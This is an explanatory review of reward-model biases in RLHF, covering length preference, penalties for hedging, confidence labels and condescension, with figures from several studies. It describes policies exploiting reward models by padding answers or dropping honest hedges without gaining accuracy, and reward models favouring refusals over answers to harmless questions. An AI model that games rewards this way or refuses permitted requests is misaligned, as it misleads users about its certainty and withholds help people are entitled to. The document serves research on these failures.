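The added text could be of mixed quality, as the answers to two WebGPT questions show. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the original policy gave one sentence about muscle memory. The policy trained with the reward model discussed muscle control, discomfort, safety and medical conditions, and concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice. When asked which mixture a magnet could separate, the original policy chose paper cups and plastic cups. The trained policy correctly chose iron and aluminium nails, then discussed all the other options.

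### Why the reward model was the likely source

Singhal and colleagues tested whether changing PPO would stop the growth in length. They tried strengthening the drift penalty, rescaling scores, deducting reward for length and removing long outputs from training. Some runs failed to train. In the rest, responses were usually shorter than under standard PPO but always longer than the original policy's. Changing the reward model's training data could have a larger effect. After the researchers balanced Stack's comparisons by length, the policy averaged 148 tokens and beat the standard one in 57% of comparisons.

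The reward models' scores also followed length closely. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The training comparisons favoured length much less, with the longer response winning 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, WebGPT's 55.7% win rate corresponds to a score difference of only 0.23 points, but its correlation of 0.72 means that length accounts for roughly half of the variation in scores among answers to the same question.

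To see how a weak preference became a strong one, the researchers followed each training pair over several passes through the data. On most pairs, the reward model never clearly favoured either response. When it did, it usually favoured the longer one, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter response was labelled better. Length was easy to learn, and the reward model learned little else from most of the data. In the invented hedging example, the feature with the stronger signal also received disproportionate weight.

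A reward model's preference for length also depends on what the comparisons reward. Singhal and colleagues trained another reward model on comparisons about harmlessness alone, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. They suggest that short responses, such as refusals to answer, are often harmless. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found a strong positive correlation between score and length over 4,000 responses for a reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, so including harmlessness data evidently did not remove the preference for length.

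Ordinary training still produces this preference for length. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained a plain Bradley–Terry reward model from a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on 40,000 comparisons. They tested it on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between score and length was 0.488. The model picked the better response only 33.6% of the time, worse than guessing, compared with 76.4% on the easy part. Their design, which pushes the model to base its score on a few factors, lowered the correlation to 0.123.

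### Newer reward models that penalise length

The developers of leading reward models now choose their training comparisons partly to prevent a preference for length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four such models and an older one built on the DeBERTa network. They used GSM8K, a public set of grade-school mathematics problems, because a solution can be made much longer without changing whether it is correct.

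An eight-billion-parameter Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers took one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The researchers then had the same model rewrite each correct solution at two to three times its length or more, adding explanation but keeping the answer. These verbose versions averaged 477 words. The researchers counted how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, first using the concise correct solution and then the verbose one. By their standard, a reward model may take length into account, but extra length should not make a correct solution lose to an incorrect one.

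| Reward model | Concise correct beats incorrect | Verbose correct beats incorrect | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The DeBERTa reward model can't distinguish correct mathematical solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it appears to do so fairly well when the correct solution is longer. A benchmark whose correct answers happened to be longer would therefore greatly overstate the model's accuracy.

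The four newer models have the opposite problem. Because the incorrect solution is the same in both columns, AllenAI-Llama-8B's fall of 25 points means that it scored the incorrect solution below the concise correct one but above the verbose correct one on at least a quarter of the problems. Skywork-Llama-8B did the same on at least 7.5% of the problems, even though it led the public ranking on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, when Fein and colleagues wrote their paper.

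Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to overcorrecting for the preference for length. This is plausible, but they studied finished reward models and did not train matching ones with and without the selected data. The starting language model also seems to matter, because the three Skywork models share a training pipeline but differ in their penalties. The verbose solutions may also have been worse, since a fairly small model wrote them by expanding finished solutions, which can add confusion as well as explanation. It would be fair to give a confused solution a lower score, but scoring it below an incorrect one is hard to defend.

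### Three measures of a preference for length

Skywork-Llama-8B penalises verbosity in the mathematics test, but its scores on RewardBench 2 tend to rise with length (rank correlation 0.267). These results are compatible because they measure different things.

The correlation on RewardBench 2 is pooled across the responses to all prompts. A within-prompt correlation compares only responses to the same prompt. A controlled rewrite changes the length of a single response while keeping its content as constant as possible.

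Suppose that a reward model gives 2 points for each useful fact in a response and deducts 1 point for every 100 words. It scores two responses to an arithmetic problem and two to a request for travel advice:

| Prompt | Words | Useful facts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problem | 100 | 2 | 3 |
| Arithmetic problem | 200 | 2 | 2 |
| Travel advice | 300 | 4 | 5 |
| Travel advice | 400 | 5 | 6 |

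The pooled correlation between length and score is +0.85. The longer response to the arithmetic problem scores lower, however, while the longer response to the travel request scores higher because its extra 100 words include another useful fact. Adding 100 empty words to any of the four responses lowers its score by 1. The reward model therefore has a fixed penalty for words, which only this controlled rewrite reliably reveals.

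Another weakness of the pooled correlation is that it can change when the training loss does not. As with the earlier bonus for tax-law questions, adding 6 points to both arithmetic scores would leave the loss unchanged, but the four scores would become 9, 8, 5 and 6, and the pooled correlation would be −0.85.

Fein and colleagues provide all three measures for the same five reward models. For the within-prompt correlations, a one-billion-parameter Llama model generated 64 responses to each of 512 general instructions from AlpacaEval and 807 GSM8K problems.

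| Reward model | Pooled, RewardBench 2 | Within prompt, AlpacaEval | Within prompt, GSM8K | Verbose rewrite, change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.611 | +0.168 | +0.297 | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.267 | +0.134 | +0.022 | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.465 | +0.088 | −0.024 | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.296 | +0.065 | −0.005 | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | +0.369 | −0.061 | +0.030 | −25.0 |

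DeBERTa favours length on every measure. The other four have clearly positive pooled correlations, but their within-prompt correlations are small and the verbose rewrite lowers their accuracy. Skywork-Llama-8B resembles the invented reward model. Its scores rise a little with length on general instructions, hardly change with length in mathematics, and fall when a correct solution is padded. The longer responses to general instructions probably often contain more of what it rewards, but the correlations alone can't confirm this because they don't measure what the responses contained.

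Best-of-N selection compares only responses to the same prompt, so correcting the pooled correlation may not help. Fein and colleagues tested an earlier correction method on the AlpacaEval responses. It reduced the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size of the within-prompt correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.116.

When a language model makes a controlled rewrite, it rarely changes only what it was told to change. *RATE* (2024), a paper on measuring what affects reward models' scores, gives the example of a text with typing errors. The rewrite also corrects the errors, which may raise its score regardless of the feature under study. *RATE* solves this with the double rewriting that Bharadwaj and colleagues also used, so that neither version being compared has the errors. In a test where the researchers knew the true effect, this method recovered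 it, while a single rewrite and a simple comparison of responses with and without the feature both failed. *RATE* also applied the method to real reward models and concluded that much of the reported preference for length may come from faulty measurement.

Fein and colleagues used a single rewrite, comparing original concise solutions with rewritten verbose ones, so part of the difference may come from the rewriting itself. Shortening the verbose solutions again and comparing those versions would show how much. DeBERTa's within-prompt correlation of 0.297 on GSM8K is separate evidence of a preference for length, because those responses were not rewritten. The newer models' within-prompt correlations on GSM8K are close to zero, so the evidence that they penalise length in mathematics comes mainly from the rewrites.

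### Length as a sign of information

Even the strong correlations from 2023 don't prove that a reward model was wrong to favour long responses, since a longer answer may simply contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, developed this defence by dividing the quality of a response into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

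Desirability is the probability that an annotator finds the response acceptable, which depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxicity. Hu and colleagues define it as independent of length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which they estimate from its entropy. More varied text has higher entropy. In their account, length helps a response win mainly by increasing its information mass.

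To test this, they used GPT-4 both to write responses and to judge them. Pasting the same response three times in a row added length but no information, and the result lost to the single copy more often than it won. Responses padded with broad, unrelated details did much worse than ordinary ones, while those with more relevant detail did better, so GPT-4 was not simply choosing the longer text.

People also preferred detail. Hu and colleagues had 25 technology professionals and researchers judge responses to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. Concise responses beat GPT-4's ordinary ones 10.8% of the time, while detailed responses beat them 61.6% of the time. When each response was compared with another in the same 200-word range, concise responses won 29.6% of the time and detailed ones 56.0%. Matching lengths therefore moved both win rates nearly halfway to 50%. Length may also explain some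 of the remaining difference, because the ranges are wide. The comparison responses in the shortest range averaged 146 words, and a concise response could be much shorter.

Hu and colleagues also gave concise, ordinary and detailed responses to ten widely used reward models. All ten scored the detailed responses highest on average and the concise ones lowest, the same order as people's preferences. The models' preference for length is therefore no evidence of a mistake for these responses. It is harder to judge whether they favoured length too strongly, since their scores are on different scales.

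The defence has limits, as a further experiment shows. GPT-4 wrote responses in five length ranges, and GPT-4 as judge compared them with its ordinary responses, which averaged 364 words:

| Average words | Average entropy per response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

Between 708 and 913 words, entropy continued to rise while the win rate fell. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to very long responses becoming less desirable, for instance because they are less consistent. That may well be right, but they did not measure desirability separately for these responses. Without that measurement, the theory can explain almost any result, because a long response's win can be attributed to more information and its loss to lower desirability.

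The mathematics test has the same difficulty, because a verbose solution adds explanation. DeBERTa's higher score for it could reflect a preference for information, and Skywork's lower score could reflect a judgment about whether the extra explanation is desirable. But DeBERTa was only 49.5% accurate on solutions of similar length, so it is unlikely to favour the verbose version because its mathematics is better. The WebGPT reward model's confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where people had chosen the shorter answer, which also suggests that it relied on length itself. The information in longer responses explains much of why people choose them, and so why length predicts choices in the training data, but it explains less well why some reward models depend so strongly on length.

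### When a preference for brevity is correct

People sometimes prefer the shorter answer. Hu and colleagues report that, on an AlpacaEval instruction to decide whether a tweet is offensive, GPT-4 preferred an answer with hundreds of words of reasoning, while people preferred the shorter one. When two answers both give readers everything they need, the shorter one saves time. Many people would probably prefer the 171-word solution to a grade-school problem over the 477-word version, so a reward model that scores the shorter solution higher may well reflect their preference accurately.

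A reward model that penalises verbosity favours a concise incorrect answer over a verbose correct one only when the penalty is larger than the reward for correctness. Suppose that a correct answer scores 2 points more than an incorrect one and that a verbose answer loses 1 point. A verbose correct answer then scores 1 point more than a concise incorrect one, so under the Bradley–Terry rule it has a 73% chance of being chosen. If the penalty is 3 points, the verbose correct answer scores 1 point less and its chance falls to 27%.

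A reward model detects some mistakes more easily than others, so the score gap between correct and incorrect solutions varies between problems. Suppose the correct solution is longer and loses 1 point for verbosity. On a simple problem, where it might otherwise lead by 5 points, it would still rank first. On a problem where it would otherwise lead by only 0.5 points, the penalty would put the incorrect solution ahead. A moderate preference for brevity is therefore most likely to cause errors on problems where the reward model already scores correct and incorrect solutions similarly.

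Shorter answers can also leave out something the reader needs. A student learning arithmetic may want each step explained, while an adult checking a bill may only want the total. If the prompt makes this clear, a reward model can learn to prefer the longer solution for the student and the shorter one for the adult. If it doesn't, the model has to apply a general preference, which will be wrong for some readers. A model that learned to prefer short responses because refusing was often the safe choice in harmlessness comparisons could favour a refusal over a full answer to a harmless question.

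## Hedging: how expressions of uncertainty are scored

Hedging makes a correct answer slightly less useful, but it improves a wrong one by giving the reader a reason to check. For example, the capital of Vanuatu is Port Vila, so "It's Port Vila" is a slightly better answer than "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it's Port Vila". If the answer names Luganville instead, the same hedge helps. A reward model should therefore lower the score for hedging in the first case and raise it in the second, but the reward models that researchers have tested mostly lower it in both.

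Studies of this subject often merge hedging with deflection, which leaves the reader without an answer, and with two other kinds of wording. A confidence label attaches a stated level, such as "confidence: low", to an answer that is otherwise plain. Neutrality means not taking a side where people disagree, as on whether abortion is wrong, and a neutral response can be quite certain of its facts. (Stock warnings such as "consult a doctor", whose weight in the PRISM ratings was close to zero, are different again, since they can follow a fully confident answer.)

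### What annotators chose

Movva and colleagues found features of this sort in six of their seven datasets. The win-rate changes below hold length constant.

| Dataset | Feature | Win-rate change | What the description covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | Hedging and deflection |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty in place of an answer | −10 | Deflection |
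| Chatbot Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | Hedging, disclaimers, hypotheticals |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Definitive answer, no hedging or refusing | +9 | Absence of hedging and refusal |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Tentative language | +3 | Hedging |
| Reddit | Definitive answer | +8 | Absence of hedging |
| Community Alignment | Answer depends on the person's circumstances | +1 | Conditional advice |
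| PRISM | Definitive opinions | −8 | Absence of neutrality |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | Neutrality and deflection |

The HH-RLHF figure means that the response with more of the feature won about 43% of the time. The feature's description covers both hedged answers and missing ones, so the figure doesn't establish that annotators disliked hedging. If 70% of these responses deflected and won 40% of their comparisons, while the other 30% hedged and won half, the overall win rate would be 43% with no penalty for hedging. It would also be 43% if annotators disliked both equally. Annotators in this dataset even preferred deflection when the request was unethical. Movva and colleagues conclude that a reward model might learn from such data to avoid any uncertainty, when annotators may only have wanted an answer.

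Only the tentative language feature in PKU-SafeRLHF comes close to isolating hedging, and it gained 3 points. Just seven of that dataset's sixteen features had a statistically reliable link with people's choices, and this effect is among the smaller ones, so it may well be zero. The dataset is also about safety, so a tentative reply to a dangerous request may have won because it was less useful to someone planning harm.

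On Reddit, people who know a subject probably hedge less than people who are guessing. The 8-point advantage for definitive answers could therefore reflect better information as much as a preference for confidence. The analysis leaves out questions with a correct answer, so it can't separate these two explanations or show whether people welcome hedging on a factual claim that might be wrong.

PRISM's participants disliked definitive opinions, but they disliked refusals to give any opinion even more. Movva and colleagues interpret this as a wish for responses that engage with controversial topics in a balanced way. A 9-point advantage for a neutral, formal tone supports this interpretation, but a neutral tone that avoids personal opinions had an 8-point disadvantage. The short descriptions of these features are too rough to establish how much neutrality people wanted. Preferences about neutrality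 on topics like abortion are also a poor guide to how people judge hedging on factual questions, such as what the capital of Vanuatu is.

In an earlier study, *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) collected 105 expressions of uncertainty and 76 of certainty from language models' answers, then searched for such expressions in four comparison datasets, including HH-RLHF and WebGPT. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%).

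When the two texts in a comparison differed in how certain they sounded, annotators chose the uncertain one 9% less often than a plain one and 8% less often than an emphatic one. Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators were biased against uncertainty but not towards certainty. But annotators also preferred plain texts to emphatic ones by 9%, so part of the effect may be a preference for text with no markers of certainty or uncertainty. The comparison between uncertain and emphatic texts is better evidence of a specific dislike of uncertainty. That dislike is small, and searching for phrases doesn't show whether an answer followed the hedge.

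### Errors that annotators miss in confident answers

Annotators may choose confident responses partly because they think they are more accurate. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by having five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under different hidden instructions. One instruction asked for an authoritative and persuasive response, and another for a response "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the responses' overall quality, marked their errors and judged how assertive they were. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error, to estimate its true rate.

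The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers. The shortfall was larger for assertive responses and smaller for cautious ones, so people were more likely to miss an error when the response sounded confident. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in those written under the ordinary instruction, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers attribute the lower true error rate to cautious responses being shorter and making fewer claims that could be wrong.

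Perceived assertiveness correlated strongly with overall quality (0.68), but the cautious instruction changed much more than tone, raising the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. When one model was asked how to make sloe gin, its cautious version said it knew little about it, described how to make ordinary gin and suggested a recipe website. A low rating for that response is weak evidence about hedging, because the response doesn't answer the question. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out when they compared error rates, so the finding about missed errors is more secure than the correlation. They also note that people could be judging responses as more assertive because they are good, rather than the reverse.

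Errors that annotators miss change the labels a reward model trains on. Suppose one response states a wrong date flatly and another gives the right date with "probably". An annotator who doesn't check the date may choose the first. With enough such comparisons, a reward model could penalise hedged correct answers even if annotators had no objection to the word "probably".

### What a hedge is worth to a reader

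A hedge is useful if it leads readers to check the answers that need checking. Zhou and colleagues studied this with a trivia game in which an imaginary assistant called Marvin answered questions about the capitals of little-known countries. Players chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. In the first version, 25 people saw only the opening words of each answer, such as "I think it's". They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the opening was emphatic or plain, and about 10% of the time when it was hedged. They therefore treated plain answers, which had no marker of certainty or doubt, as confident ones.

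Later versions showed the whole answer and kept score. A player gained 1 point for relying on a correct answer, lost 1 for relying on a wrong one, and got 0 for looking it up. We can estimate the average score for each kind of answer by multiplying these points by the reliance rates. A direct answer gains the player 0.9 points on average if it is correct and loses 0.9 if it is wrong. A hedged answer gains 0.1 if it is correct and loses 0.1 if it is wrong.

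This is the same order that Fein and colleagues propose as the standard for a reward model that is capable of the task:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

where r is the score. No fixed weight for hedging can produce this order, except a weight of zero. The first inequality requires that the hedge not raise the score of a correct answer, and the last requires that it not lower the score of a wrong one. A reward model that distinguishes all four cases needs a weight for hedging that changes sign with the correctness of the answer.

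Scoring the answers about Vanuatu in three ways shows the difference. The calibrated scorer uses the values from the trivia game. The other two give the direct answers the same scores but deduct a fixed amount for any hedge.

| Answer | Calibrated scorer | Fixed penalty of 0.8 | Fixed penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer is Port Vila." | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Port Vila." | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.1 |
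| "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Luganville." | −0.1 | −1.7 | −2.9 |
| "The answer is Luganville." | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

With the smaller penalty, both correct answers still score above both wrong ones, but a policy about to answer Luganville scores higher if it does so without hedging. The larger penalty also puts the confident wrong answer above the hedged correct one.

A real reward model often can't determine with certainty which answer is right. If it assigns probability p to an answer being correct, the direct version is worth 0.9 × (2p − 1) on average and the hedged version 0.1 × (2p − 1). The right penalty for the hedge is the difference, 0.8 × (2p − 1). The penalty is 0.72 at p = 0.95 and zero at p = 0.5, and at p = 0.2 it becomes a bonus of 0.48. A calibrated scorer therefore doesn't need certainty about every answer, but its penalty for hedging has to rise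 with the probability that the answer is correct.

### How reward models score hedged answers

Fein and colleagues tested the same five reward models they used in their work on length. They used four sets of questions: GSM8K-MC, a multiple-choice version of the grade-school mathematics problems; MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects; PlausibleQA, which has factual questions with believable wrong answers; and BigBench, a mixed collection of reasoning tasks. Each answer appeared once as "The answer is ..." and once with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of it, so the two versions differed only in the hedge, which added seven words.

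The percentages below are simple averages over the four sets. The last two columns compare the correct answer with a hedge to the same answer without one. "Model right" covers the questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest when nothing was hedged, and "model wrong" covers the rest.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong beats direct wrong | Hedged correct beats direct wrong | Fall in accuracy when the correct answer is hedged | Direct correct beats hedged correct, model right | Direct correct beats hedged correct, model wrong |
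|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 points | 70% | 54% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 points | 99% | 91% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 points | 97% | 92% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 points | 95% | 74% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 points | 98% | 94% |

All five models usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was direct. They also made more mistakes when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Fein and colleagues print this figure with a percent sign in their main text, but their detailed results show that it means points. If the four sets count equally, accuracy fell from about 66% to about 44%, so a hedged correct answer lost to a direct wrong one more often than it won.

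The last two columns come closest to the test that the Vanuatu example suggests. When a reward model scores the correct answer below a wrong one, the correct answer is doubtful by the model's own scores, so a hedge should lower its score only a little or even raise it. For the three Skywork models, the hedged version scored below the direct one almost as often on these questions as on the ones they got right. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version higher on every GSM8K-MC question in both groups. Its penalty there seems to be a reaction to the phrase, regardless of how hard the question was. Fein and colleagues could easily reduce such penalties by removing a single direction from a model's internal state, which also suggests a reaction to the phrase.

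AllenAI-Llama-8B behaved quite differently on PlausibleQA, where it scored the hedged wrong answer above the direct wrong one 62.6% of the time. It scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version in 84.6% of cases when it was right about the question, but in only 23.5% when it was wrong, so hedging usually raised the score in those cases. This is close to the calibrated pattern and is evidence from 2026 that a reward model can favour a hedge in the right circumstances. The same model scored a hedged wrong answer higher only 5.6% of the time on GSM8K-MC and 8.5% on BigBench, so whatever it learned about doubtful facts did not extend to arithmetic.

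DeBERTa has the mildest penalty, but it prefers the correct answer to a wrong one only about half the time on these questions, so it had few correct choices to lose. Zhou and colleagues had already tested this model with openings such as "I think it's" in reply to questions about capitals. The average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings implies that a plain one would win 99.7% of the time. In the datasets that trained this model, the annotators' preference for plain over hedged text corresponds to a gap of less than 0.2.

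That looks like the exaggeration of a weak preference that occurred with length, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the openings contained no answer, so the reward model was scoring fragments unlike most of its training data. When Fein and colleagues tested DeBERTa on complete answers, the direct correct version won at most 79% of the time on any of the four question sets. That is still more than the annotators' choices would suggest, but much less than 99.7%.

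All these results come from adding one hedge, "I'm not entirely sure", to short answers to questions with a known solution. That hedge describes the speaker's confidence. A reward model might score a hedge about the evidence, such as "the evidence for this is mixed", differently, particularly in a long answer where only one claim is in doubt.

### Confidence labels

A reward model could penalise tentative phrasing and still score explicit statements of confidence accurately. Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how reward models score explicit confidence by adding ratings from 0 to 10 to responses and recording the scores. Fein and colleagues adapted this design by replacing the numbers with "low", "medium" and "high", because some reward models gave higher scores to responses with particular numbers.

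They first checked whether the reward model gave the correct answer the highest score. Then they added each of the three labels to the correct answer and noted which version scored highest. A calibrated reward model should favour "high" on questions it gets right and "low" on questions it gets wrong, so the two results would be strongly positively correlated.

| Reward model | Correlation between preferred label and correctness |
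|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 |

Even the highest of these correlations is modest. Suppose a reward model gets 70 of 100 questions right and there are only two confidence labels, "high" and "low". If "high" scores best on 63 of the 70 questions the model gets right and on 21 of the 30 it gets wrong, the correlation between the preferred label and correctness is 0.25. The model would still encourage overconfidence on 70% of its mistakes. The correlation measures whether the preferred label changes with correctness, so it can be positive even when "high" scores best on nearly every question.

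The models also rank differently on confidence labels than on hedges. Skywork-Llama-8B has the best correlation for the labels, yet it penalized "I'm not entirely sure" more than most of the other models did. Its internal state evidently contains some information about whether an answer is right, and its scores for the labels reflect that information more than its scores for the hedge do. The training data could explain this difference. People rarely write "confidence: low" at the end of an answer, whereas hedging phrases in comparisons have often accompanied poor responses. Fein and colleagues did not test this explanation.

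### How large a penalty is reasonable

Reward models can be defended for penalising hedging to some extent, because people are better off with a direct correct answer. The order proposed by Fein and colleagues allows for this by putting the direct correct answer first. In the trivia game, hedging a correct answer loses 0.8 points, while a direct wrong answer scores 1.8 points less than a direct correct one. A 0.8-point penalty would therefore never put a hedged correct answer below a direct wrong one. This defence justifies a preference of the kind in the fifth column of the table, where the model is right about the question, but not the fall in accuracy or the low scores for hedged wrong answers.

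A better defence is that hedges carry information about errors. Zhou and colleagues put MMLU questions to nine language models from 2023, and most of the prompts asked for an indication of certainty. Answers that expressed certainty were correct 53% of the time, and those that expressed uncertainty only 32% of the time. When a reward model compares two different answers and can't check either, it therefore makes sense to score the hedged one lower. A reward model that learned this from its training comparisons was learning at least partly about correctness.

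But this reasoning applies only when the two answers make different claims. It gives no reason to prefer "The answer is Luganville" to a hedged version of the same claim, since they are equally wrong. It also weakens once a policy is trained on the scores, because the policy can drop "I'm not entirely sure" without becoming more accurate about Vanuatu. A missing hedge is then no longer evidence of accuracy.

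The right penalty for a hedge also depends on the stakes. In the trivia game, a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, so relying on an answer is worthwhile when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer did nine times as much harm, as might be true of a medicine's dose, relying on it would be worthwhile only above 90%. A hedge on an answer that is 80% likely to be right would therefore be useful to a patient but a nuisance to a quiz player. Zhou and colleagues likewise argue that the threshold for expressing certainty should be lower for entertainment than for critical tasks. A reward model could learn to adjust the penalty based on the prompt if its comparisons included both high-stakes and low-stakes prompts.

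Unnecessary hedges did lead players to make worse choices in later versions of the game, each of which lasted 50 rounds and had 25 new players. When Marvin's wording always matched its accuracy, players made the right choice 97% of the time. In another version, Marvin hedged on five correct answers among the first 20, and players were right only 66% of the time in the rounds with unreliable wording. They were right 98% of the time once the wording became reliable. When Marvin was instead emphatic about five wrong answers, players were right 76% of the time at first and only 86% afterwards. They also started to rely slightly more often on hedged answers, all of which were wrong.

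Misplaced hedges thus did more immediate damage, but the effects of misplaced confidence continued after the misplaced confidence had stopped. The groups were small, the players were all in the United States, and 30 reliable rounds is a short time for trust to recover. Still, the result gives little support for a reward model that treats a needless hedge as worse than a confident error.

### Hedging in trained policies

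A fixed penalty for hedging removes useful hedges from a policy's answers along with needless ones. Suppose that a policy hedges 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its correct ones, and that the reward model deducts 2 points for any hedge. Ideal reinforcement learning with β = 1 multiplies the odds of hedging by exp(−2), or about 0.14, so the policy then hedges 8% of its wrong answers and 1.5% of its correct ones. If the reward model instead deducted 2 points for hedging a correct answer and added 2 for hedging a wrong one, the policy would hedge 83% of its wrong answers and 1.5% of its correct ones.

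Historical evidence on real policies fits the first outcome. Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3: the original language model, one trained on examples of good responses, and one trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The first two expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, while the third expressed certainty more often. Meta's Llama 2 models showed the same reversal between the original and finished versions, though the finished versions had been through both kinds of training. When prompts didn't ask for an indication of certainty, only 5% of answers contained any marker of certainty or uncertainty.

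Annotators had shown no preference for emphatic wording, so the rise in expressions of certainty needs explaining. DeBERTa's scores suggest a possible reason. It scored emphatic openings well below plain ones and hedged openings lower still, so a policy trained on such scores would mostly drop both, starting with the hedges. But OpenAI and Meta used their own reward models, so this is only a guess about why their policies write as they do.

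Hosking and colleagues saw a related pattern in Llama 2 13B Chat, whose responses were more assertive than those of other models with similar quality ratings. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in more than their use of reinforcement learning. Cohere's Command 52B received similar ratings with less assertive responses, so responses did not have to be assertive for people to rate them highly.

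## Condescension, lecturing and refusals

Condescension is a tone that treats the reader as less able or less moral than the speaker, and it includes unrequested lectures. Even an accurate and suitably confident answer can be condescending. Condescension is harder to measure than hedging because the same sentence may insult one reader and help another. It also tends to be hard to separate from refusals in comparisons, since a language model that refuses a request may explain at length why the request was wrong.

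### Why readers disagree about condescension

According to *TalkDown* (Wang and Potts, 2019), condescension arises when the speaker assumes they have a higher social status than the listener and the listener disagrees. The words themselves may even be praise. A remark that is entirely friendly between friends may seem highly condescending when a customer makes it to a shop assistant. "A percentage is a number out of 100" might annoy an accountant, though it helps a child with homework.

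Wang and Potts collected examples by searching Reddit for replies that quoted part of a comment and used a word related to condescension. Crowdworkers judged whether each quoted passage was condescending, and labeled 65.2% of the 4,992 usable examples that way. Agreement was moderate to substantial, with a kappa of 0.593. (Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.) However, the crowdworkers could also see the reply, in which another user had often complained about the tone, whereas a reward model has to score a response before anyone has reacted to it.

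*Don't Patronize Me!* (Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2020) found lower agreement between annotators on news stories. Two expert annotators marked 10,637 paragraphs about groups such as refugees, homeless people and disabled people as condescending, borderline or neither. The definition of condescension covered language that shows a superior attitude or presents people as objects of pity, often with good intentions. The annotators gave the same label about 86% of the time, but chance alone would have produced about 77% agreement because most paragraphs were plainly free of condescension. Kappa was therefore only 0.41, and it rose to 0.61 without the borderline cases.

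The annotators also sorted the condescending passages into seven categories. The one closest to a lecturing assistant is "authority voice", in which a writer speaks for a group or advises its members about their own situation. Agreement on this category was 48%, the lowest of the seven. The passages were written by journalists about these groups rather than to them, so the figure may not apply to an assistant's replies. Still, if experts disagree this much, ordinary annotators' choices probably give only a noisy signal about lecturing.

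Automatic detectors have had limited success with these labels. Wang and Potts trained BERT, a language model from 2018, and tested it on a set with 20 ordinary comments for each condescending one. They used macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and gives both classes equal weight. The detector scored 0.650 given only the quoted passage and 0.684 given the text before it as well. Labelling every comment as ordinary would have scored 0.488.

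That gain is modest for researchers who expected context to be decisive. But the context included only the writer's own preceding words, not the message they were answering or any information about the reader. The detector also found its highest rate of condescension on a forum for jokes, and Wang and Potts suggest it may have misclassified irony as condescension.

Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos (2026), in *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin*, trained BERT on the news paragraphs. The model found about half of the 105 condescending paragraphs in the test set, and 56.5% of the paragraphs it flagged were condescending according to the annotators. Current language models are much stronger than BERT and may do considerably better, so these scores mainly suggest that the task is subtle.

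### A paired test for reward models

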